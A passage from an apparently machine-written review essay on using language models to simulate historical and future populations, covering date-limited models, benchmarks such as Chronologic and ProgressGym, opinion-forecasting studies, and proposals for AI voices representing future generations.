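| TimeCapsule | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Talkie could explain about nine events from after its training cutoff, and the 1913 model could explain about seven. TimeCapsule could explain none, but this proves little because it could hardly explain earlier events either.

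The leaks show how hard it is to keep later text out. The 1913 model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that began before 1913. The library's catalogue dated each journal by its first year, so volumes published decades later passed the filter.

Leaked values are much harder to find than leaked events, as Luo and colleagues point out. If a few volumes from the 1950s made the model slightly more tolerant of divorce, its answers could pass for the views of a liberal writer in 1913.

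Teaching a model to hold a conversation is another way to introduce modern language and behaviour, because developers normally use answers written by living people or modern models. Talkie's developers took questions and answers from reference works published before 1931, according to Willison (2026). But Luo and colleagues warn that training on feedback from a modern AI model, a method they associate with Talkie, brings modern language and behaviour back in. They limited their own model's training answers to words from a source passage written before 1913 and common function words such as "the", though a modern model still wrote many of the questions.

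Strict cutoffs also make models less capable. On a test of common sense, Talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as the 48.8% scored by a modern model from 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. Part of the gap may come from the test's modern wording, but text is also scarce. Luo and colleagues had to train on their corpus more than twice because there is only so much writing from 1913.

### Two readers who rejected real Victorian prose

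Grigorian and Yaghoobian first tested how well TimeCapsule predicted unseen Victorian prose. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the actual text. TimeCapsule scored 37.6, better than the modern model GPT-2 (68.8) but much worse than Mistral-7B (16.5), which is newer and larger than GPT-2. A model can therefore predict Victorian prose well even if it was also trained on later writing.

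Two English scholars then read ten genuine Victorian passages and ten from TimeCapsule. They mistook 45% of the genuine passages for machine-made ones (the paper's summary rounds this to about 40%). One scholar rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar" came from the 1990s. He also accepted a generated passage about a country parish as real because it was so boring.

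This is weak evidence that TimeCapsule writes like a Victorian. The other scholar identified all ten generated passages, but he was so suspicious that he also rejected four or five real ones. Together the two were right in 27 of 40 judgements, where guessing would give 20. The result mainly shows that readers who expect machine-made text start to mistake real text for it, which makes expert judgement a poor way to validate a simulation of the past.

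Grigorian and Yaghoobian also argue that the model's mistakes are informative. When prompted with the word "computer", TimeCapsule wrote about an enlarged and infected lung. They suggest that the model moved from calculation to mortality statistics and then to disease, topics that the medical and insurance writing of the time might have linked. That is possible, but they didn't test it, and a small model that strays from the subject could produce the same sentence.

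### A benchmark for both routes

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared present-day and date-limited models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Most questions come with a description of who is answering. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should match the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who gave the credit to Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report of 1882, which credited Macaulay, so an answer can sound old and still be wrong.

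The benchmark has two tests. In the first, a model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to the real answer than to any of the wrong ones. In the second, the model writes its own answer and another language model judges it. On simpler questions, an answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good as the real one. On harder questions, it gets partial credit on a scale where real answers average 90.

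| Test | Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Talkie, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Choosing | Talkie's design, modern web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Choosing | Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Writing | Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Writing | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Writing | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
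| Writing | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie scored highest on the first test. The model in the second row is a fair control because it has the same design and training budget as Talkie but was trained on different text, so old text clearly helped. Modern models can do worse than guessing because they assign low probability to the wording of the real answers. Talkie's 24.9% for passages and dialogue isn't impressive either, since guessing among three to seven wrong answers and the right one would score roughly 12 to 25%.

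In the second test, the newest commercial models did far better than the others, and commercial models have improved quickly. On average, GPT-4o's answers looked 79 years too modern, while GPT-6 Astra's looked only 4. The 2025 finding that prompting can't produce period style therefore no longer holds for the best models.

The models' writing is still recognisably an imitation. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever seems strange about the past, for example by filling novels with "thee" and "thou" or making female characters too pious. This resembles the stereotyping in simulations of living groups. The models also rely only partly on the description of the speaker. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score for passages and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which is 80% of the original score.

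The two tests measure different abilities, and simulating a population requires the one measured by the first. A model can pass the second test by writing one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning. It might imitate Basu perfectly without showing how many Indian historians agreed with him. The model's probabilities would show this only if they matched how often people of the period expressed each view. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is good enough for such research.

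They also suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about the past using what they learned in training, rather than from models trained without text from later periods. That could work for a classroom exercise, but it wouldn't help a historian who wants to know whether people in 1913 could have foreseen the war, because hindsight could affect the answers of a model trained on accounts of the war.

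### Changing what living people believe

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie for a different purpose. People tend to believe that morals have declined, although repeated surveys show little change. The study randomly assigned 240 British and American participants to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral judgements. One task was to complete a sentence about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household.

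Before and after, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. In the Talkie group, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the rating for people today hardly changed. The gap between past and present changed by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15).

Success here means changing a living person's belief, and Talkie might do that just as well if it were wrong about 1930. Participants also knew that they were talking to a historical model, and many asked it about race and the role of women. Its answers may have lowered their opinion of the past in general. The researchers measured the effect only minutes after the conversations.

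The paper checks Talkie's accuracy on eight of its twelve moral questions by comparing the side Talkie usually took with the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll. The two agreed on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls 36% of the time, so the check can't show that Talkie reflects public opinion. It also isn't a fair test of Talkie, because the polls began in the mid-1930s and some of the questions date from the 1960s.

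### Who got into print

Even a perfect model of old books would represent the people who wrote them rather than the whole population. In TimeCapsule's training text, "he", "him" and "his" appear five times as often as "she" and "her", and 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal. India appears more often than Ireland or Italy, but mainly as a place for the British to govern, trade with or convert. A simulation of an Indian labourer would therefore be based mostly on what officials and missionaries wrote about Indian labourers.

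Grigorian and Yaghoobian keep these biases on purpose, because removing them would hide how Victorian writers thought. In their model, "progress" is closely associated with "empire" and "dominion", whereas in a modern model it is closer to "improvement" and "machine". Keeping these associations is right for a study of Victorian print, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for the Victorian population. They acknowledge that the model under-represents working-class people, colonised people and oral traditions.

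The 1913 model has a similar problem, since almost 98% of its training text comes from Harvard's library. The text also includes some ordinary speech, from the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence. But these records make up only 0.07% of the text, and the witnesses could speak only about what the court asked them.

For the Chronologic benchmark, the researchers sought out neglected voices, adding books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities such as Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. This makes the benchmark more varied, but anyone who published an English book in Madras was still unusual there. Underwood and colleagues say that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different and very difficult benchmark.

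Reweighting can't add the views of people who never got into print. Rectification would need answers from a random sample of those people, and nobody collected any. Even for Talkie, the polls nearest in time come from the mid-1930s, several years into the Great Depression, so using them as a correction means assuming that the Depression hardly changed what people thought.

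## Can future people be simulated?

Historians can check a simulation of dead people against what some of them wrote, but future people have written nothing, and nobody can interview a sample of them. Researchers therefore cannot measure the error that rectification would correct, have no respondents to reweight, and can fine-tune a model only on the answers of people who lived earlier.

An interviewer could discover the opinions of people in an unsurveyed settlement, because those people already exist. The opinions of people not yet born aren't settled, because they depend partly on what people alive today decide to do.

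### A different population for each course of events

Suppose a city has to choose between a railway and a motorway. The choice will affect where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. It will also affect what those children value. If the city builds the railway, perhaps 80% of its adults in 2080 will want to spend public money on trains, because they grew up using them. If it builds the motorway, perhaps only 30% will.

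A simulation of the city's residents in 2080 then has two target distributions, one for each choice. If the two choices are equally likely, the average forecast is 55% support, which describes neither population. That average might help someone betting on the outcome, but not the city council, whose decision determines which population will exist.

Even if the council knew exactly how future residents' views would be distributed under each option, that wouldn't tell it whether to build the railway or the motorway, because it can expect most people who grow up with either one to favour it.

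A researcher can simulate each possible course of events separately and state the assumptions behind each one. But ten developments that may or may not happen, such as a war or a cheap source of energy, already allow 1,024 combinations, and there are no human answers from any of them.

### Forecasts that researchers can check

Researchers can test forecasts over a few years by waiting for the next survey and measuring the error. The test is fair only if the survey's answers never reached the model, which is hard to guarantee. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) had two models fill in missing survey answers, and looked for surveys too recent for the models to have trained on. The data from a German election survey, conducted between February and April 2025, came out in June, a month before the release of one of the models. That model has no documented training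 cutoff, so its training data could include the answers. Only an American health survey, whose data came out in August 2025, was certainly new to both models.

*AI-Augmented Surveys* reports strong results for filling in missing past years. This is easier than forecasting because the model often has answers from both before and after the missing year.

Yearly surveys allow a more revealing test because they can cover the years before and after a model's training cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares simulated answers with annual surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. One of the models it tests is GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021. If a model's error jumps after its cutoff, its earlier accuracy probably came from text about those years. If the model's answers hardly change from year to year, it isn't tracking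 opinion, even if it is right in some years.

Models predicted public opinion poorly in the 2024 American election, even over only a few months. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared daily predictions from nine versions of commercial models with five polls taken between July and October. The models predicted how many voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably. Every version overstated Harris's favourability on average over the period. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points too high, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10%, and went in both directions. Internet access didn't consistently help, although a search could have found recent polls.

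The comparison wasn't quite fair to the models. The prompt asked how voters would answer an exit poll after the election, whereas the pollsters had interviewed adults, registered voters or likely voters beforehand. That difference can't plausibly explain predictions above 80% for a candidate on whom the polls showed the public almost evenly split. But the models are now old, and the prompts were simple, so the result doesn't show how well a system built for forecasting would do.

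In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict how 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, such as middle-aged women with higher education and a medium income, would answer the next wave of the World Values Survey. The prompt gave the group's most common answer from five or six years earlier. A second version added major events from the years in between, chosen for their relevance to the values behind the question. The largest improvement over a basic baseline was 31% for questions in the training data and 34% for new ones.

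This is evidence that earlier answers and events help, but the test wasn't a true forecast. The target answers date from 2017 and 2018, long before the models existed. The American events ran up to 2016, so the system also had information that a forecaster in 2011 would have lacked. A forecast for 2080 made the same way would need a list of events up to 2079. The system predicted only each group's most common answer, so a good score wouldn't show that it had captured disagreement within the group.

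### Do models know how opinions have changed?

A model that can't reproduce past changes in opinion is unlikely to predict future ones. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested whether four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could reproduce past changes. They asked each model what percentage of people in each of 40 countries would give each answer to questions from the World Values Survey. Some prompts named a year between about 1999 and 2023, and others named only the country. They then placed the human and simulated answers on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression.

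The models usually placed a country close to its latest surveyed position, but several years behind it. They understated how far countries had moved, showed movement in countries that had hardly changed, and rarely reproduced a change of direction. They made these errors about past years, even though their training data probably included a great deal of text about those years. A researcher who checked only the latest position would have missed most of these errors.

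Simulated people can also appear to change their minds when nothing has happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) asked simulated people the same questions twice. With a Qwen model, 14.9 to 18.1% of the answers from existing persona methods crossed the scale's midpoint the second time. When real people answered again after ten days, 8.1% of their answers did. The paper's own method came close to the human rate with Qwen, at 7.4%, but its rate with a Gemma model was 0.4%, which is far too consistent. Random switches in opposite directions mostly cancel in a national average, so they do the most harm in studies that follow individuals over time.

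### How errors grow with the horizon

Three kinds of error affect a forecast of the share of people who support a policy. The model may be wrong about current opinion, opinion may change in ways that nobody could predict, and the forecaster may have misjudged the long-term trend. In a simple model of opinion, where a steady trend combines with random yearly changes, the average squared error is about

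e² + s²h + s²h²/T

where e is the error in current opinion, s is the typical size of a random yearly change, h is the number of years ahead, and T is the number of years of past data behind the estimated trend. The random changes accumulate, which gives the second term. The last term grows fastest because a mistake in the yearly trend adds to the error every year.

Suppose e is 3 percentage points, s is 1.5 points and T is 25 years. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula.

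| Years ahead | Typical error | Typical error if current opinion is known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 6.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 25 | 11.0 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 18.6 points | 18.4 points |

At 50 years, a forecast of 50% support would have a 95% range from about 14% to 86%. The last column shows that correcting every skew in the model's simulation of living people would more than halve the error one year ahead but reduce it by only 1% after 50 years. More computing may not help much either, since forecasts for the American panel improved very slowly as models grew.

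The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that the trend never changes direction and that future shocks are no larger than past ones. Also, if a model's picture of a country is five years out of date, the model has to forecast five more years than the researcher thinks.

Short-term forecasts don't test a simulation of unborn people. A child born in 2027 can't take part in a survey of adults until 2045, so every forecast of adult opinion before then concerns people who are already alive, many of whom researchers could interview now. Even a perfect record over the next ten years would be weak evidence that a model can simulate people who will grow up in circumstances nobody has experienced.

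### ProgressGym and the direction of history

One way to test longer forecasts is to hide later centuries from a model and have it predict them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *ProgressGym*, from 38 gigabytes of mostly English text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, which gave them 18 models to stand in for the people of those centuries.

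The researchers wanted training methods that anticipate how values will change, to keep AI systems from entrenching present-day values. A system trained on current opinion may reinforce that opinion in its users, which could slow changes in values such as the one that ended slavery.

A set of 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions, measured each model's values. In the first task, called following, a new model receives preferences from one century after another and has to stay close to each century's values in turn. In the second, called prediction, it receives the same preferences but scores higher for being close to the values of later centuries. A third task lets the new model influence the people it learns from.

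The simplest training method fits the model to the latest century's preferences without forecasting. The forecasting methods extrapolate from past preferences and fit the model to the predicted preferences. For example, if 60% of people preferred an answer in one century and 75% in the next, a linear forecast for the century after that would be 90%. The researchers trained models with either direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With each, they either continued training the previous century's model or started afresh. The table shows scores on the prediction task, where higher is better.

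| Method | RLHF, continued | RLHF, fresh start | DPO, continued | DPO, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Second-order forecast | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

The best score came from the method that makes no forecast. Forecasting helped in some of the RLHF runs, but those scores vary too much to be strong evidence. The paper's printed formula implies that a first-order forecast repeats the latest century's preferences, so it should score as well as no forecast. With DPO it nearly does, but with RLHF the two differ by 10 to 18 points. If the code follows the formula, unstable training affected the RLHF scores more than the forecasts did. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

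The test also has no human answers. It treats the answers of a model trained on 19th-century text as the "true" values of the 19th century, so a perfect score would mean matching another model. Each historical model started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, unlike models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. The researchers acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Later work by Pi and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues covers decades rather than centuries, but it uses real survey answers, which are a much more reliable standard.

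Extrapolation assumes that a past pattern will continue. A straight line that rises 15 points per century and predicts 90% for one century predicts an impossible 105% for the next, so the trend must bend at some point, and past data may not show when. In ProgressGym's texts, the importance of religion peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. Extending the earlier rise would have predicted an even more religious age instead of the Enlightenment.

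Reversals aren't rare over shorter periods either. Daryani and colleagues found that ten countries had moved steadily in one direction since about 1999, seven seemed to have reversed direction, and four had hardly moved. For the other 19, the survey data weren't enough to tell what path they had followed. So even two decades of good surveys often fail to show whether there is a trend to extrapolate.

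### Speaking for people who can't object

Predicting what future people will think is different from arguing for what would be good for them. People who have never known a clean river may accept a polluted one, but its water will still make them ill. Some of their interests are also easier to predict than their opinions. We can be fairly sure that people in 2100 will need clean water, but we don't know how they will vote.

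Someone has to speak for future people's interests. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Misrepresentation is getting those interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or deliberate distortion. Negligence is failing to give them proper weight, for instance because protecting them would burden today's voters. Future people can't contest false claims about what they want or vote out a representative, so opportunists can claim their support for almost anything.

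A more accurate simulation could reduce misrepresentation of future people, but it wouldn't make a government care about them. A vivid simulated person might do more to counter that negligence, since Setälä points out that people rarely feel empathy for victims who appear only as statistics. However, that vividness would also make a false claim more persuasive.

Living people can check the AI systems that represent them, a safeguard that future people can't use. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a form of deliberation in which a person writes down their views, an AI agent argues for them while they are away, and the person can later inspect and correct what it said. It also describes the standard set by *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), that an agent should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. Researchers can test that standard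 by running the discussion with the person present, but they can't do this for someone who will be born in 2080.

Future people can't give consent, so political theorists have looked for a substitute. Byskov and Hyams (2022) argue in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* that a legitimate representative is someone whom future generations could reasonably be expected to accept. They compare such a representative to a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient and must consider what the patient would have wanted.

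Anyone could claim this hypothetical acceptance, so they derive two criteria from it. A representative should have lived with harms like those future people will face and be motivated to represent them fairly. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change are the best candidates, because experience gives people knowledge that experts can't pass on and tends to produce empathy. They answer the objection that these communities might prefer quick relief to long-term solutions by arguing that the same policies, such as those that reduce inequality, often help both these communities and future people.

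The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a relative usually knows something about the patient's earlier wishes. But the argument can be made without it, since Byskov and Hyams allow that hypothetical acceptance may mean giving future people's interests fair consideration, which doesn't require a forecast of their opinions. They don't discuss AI, but a language model clearly fails their first criterion because it has trained on descriptions of floods and crop failures without living through any. By their standard, a model shouldn't serve as a representative of future people, though it might help a person who does.

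Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, are more hopeful. They propose an "AI voice" for those who can't speak for themselves, such as future generations and wildlife. They separate the right to speak in a discussion from the right to decide, which gives four possible roles:

| | Can't decide | Can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Can't speak | Facilitator, who sets aside time for absent groups' concerns | Optimizer, which allocates resources by agreed criteria |
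| Can speak | Consultant, which presents analysis and advice | Collaborator, which makes proposals and votes |

They recommend involving stakeholders and experts, disclosing how the system works and what data trained it, and teaching users about its limits. They report no test of the proposal, and its main safeguard, stakeholder involvement, doesn't work for future people, who can't help design a system that represents them. Experts would have to do all the checking, and they can check a claim about sea levels in 2100 but not one about what people will then be willing to give up. Using a simulated person as a consultant is still reasonable, because people can reject its advice. Giving it a vote would in practice give an extra vote to whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt.

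### Whose judgement does the model use?

A representative can act as a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, or as a trustee, who judges what would be best for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared these roles in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for that voter.

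In one version, the model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers added the scores as Σ αᵗu(t), where u(t) is the score for period t, counting from 0, and α sets how much weight later periods get. Suppose a policy scores 40 at first and 10 points more in each later period, while rejecting it scores 60 throughout. The policy has the higher total when α is 1 (390 to 360), but the lower total when α is 0.5 (about 97 to 118).

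When the researchers gave the long term more weight, votes on disputed policies moved towards the position the model took with no voter in the prompt. GPT-4o's votes agreed with that default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from 57% to 72%. Average agreement rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters but fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the trustee votes were usually closer to the experts' view.

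These voters were imaginary, so nobody can say whether the trustee votes served their interests, and the horizon was only 30 years. The result still matters for future people because a delegate copies preferences and future people have none yet, so a model can represent them only as a trustee. The model's defaults had the most influence in that role. If someone asks a model what the people of 2100 need, the answer may mostly reflect those defaults.

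### Absent stakeholders in a student assembly

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried using simulated stakeholders in a real discussion. Nineteen students at an American university met for three days to recommend policies for a sustainable campus. In a one-hour session, a tool transcribed their conversation and had GPT-4o invent three people missing from it, typically including a local business owner or a member of the maintenance staff. The students read the three biographies, chose one person, and discussed that person's objections.

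Students gave the tool an average of 6.16 for starting discussion about missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Some groups closely followed the tool's suggestions when they added questions about the cost to small businesses to their list for an expert panel, although they rejected most of its questions. Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. But the tool may not have caused this change, because they had taken part in other discussions since the first survey and there was no control group.

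The students' approval is good evidence that the tool reminded them of people they had overlooked, but not that the simulated business owner thought like real ones, because the students were no better placed to judge that than the model. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they didn't ask any of the people the tool was supposed to represent. One student warned that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting those people.

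The simulated people were also contemporaries of the students, so anyone who doubted the simulated business owner could have asked a real one at a nearby shop. A simulated resident of 2100 could prompt an equally good discussion, but nobody could check what the resident said. Some facilitators suggested presenting the exercise as role-play, which seems right for future people too. It lets a group use the simulation to think of objections without treating it as testimony.

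### What people would think after long reflection

Some proposals aim instead for the views people would hold if they knew more and had far longer to think. Fulay and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of extrapolated volition, which would align AI with such views rather than present preferences. Qiu and colleagues likewise suggest that AI systems could help with moral philosophy. Such idealized views needn't match those of any actual future population, because people in 2100 may have thought no harder about a question than people do now, or may have forgotten a good argument.

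Deliberative polls provide the nearest thing to observed answers. Organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested simulated deliberation against one of these polls. It concludes that three properties are separate: looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and changing views in response to other participants. A polite exchange of reasons between simulated citizens may therefore come from a group that never resembled the public, or whose members would have changed their answers without hearing one another.

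A useful test would give a model only the answers people gave before a real deliberation and have it predict their answers afterward. The model should at least beat a forecast that nobody changes their mind. Success would show that it can predict how a few days of discussion affect living people. Predicting the effect of years of reflection would again mean extrapolating a trend without any observations of its later stages.

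Long reflection may not lead to one answer either. Two well-informed, sincere groups with the same starting views could reach different conclusions because they heard the arguments in a different order. There would then be several target distributions, as there are for the city choosing between a railway and a motorway. A researcher could run the simulated discussion many times with the arguments in different orders. If the conclusions varied widely, reporting only one would be misleading. If they always agreed, the agreement might come from the model rather than from the arguments, and there are no human answers to check this against.
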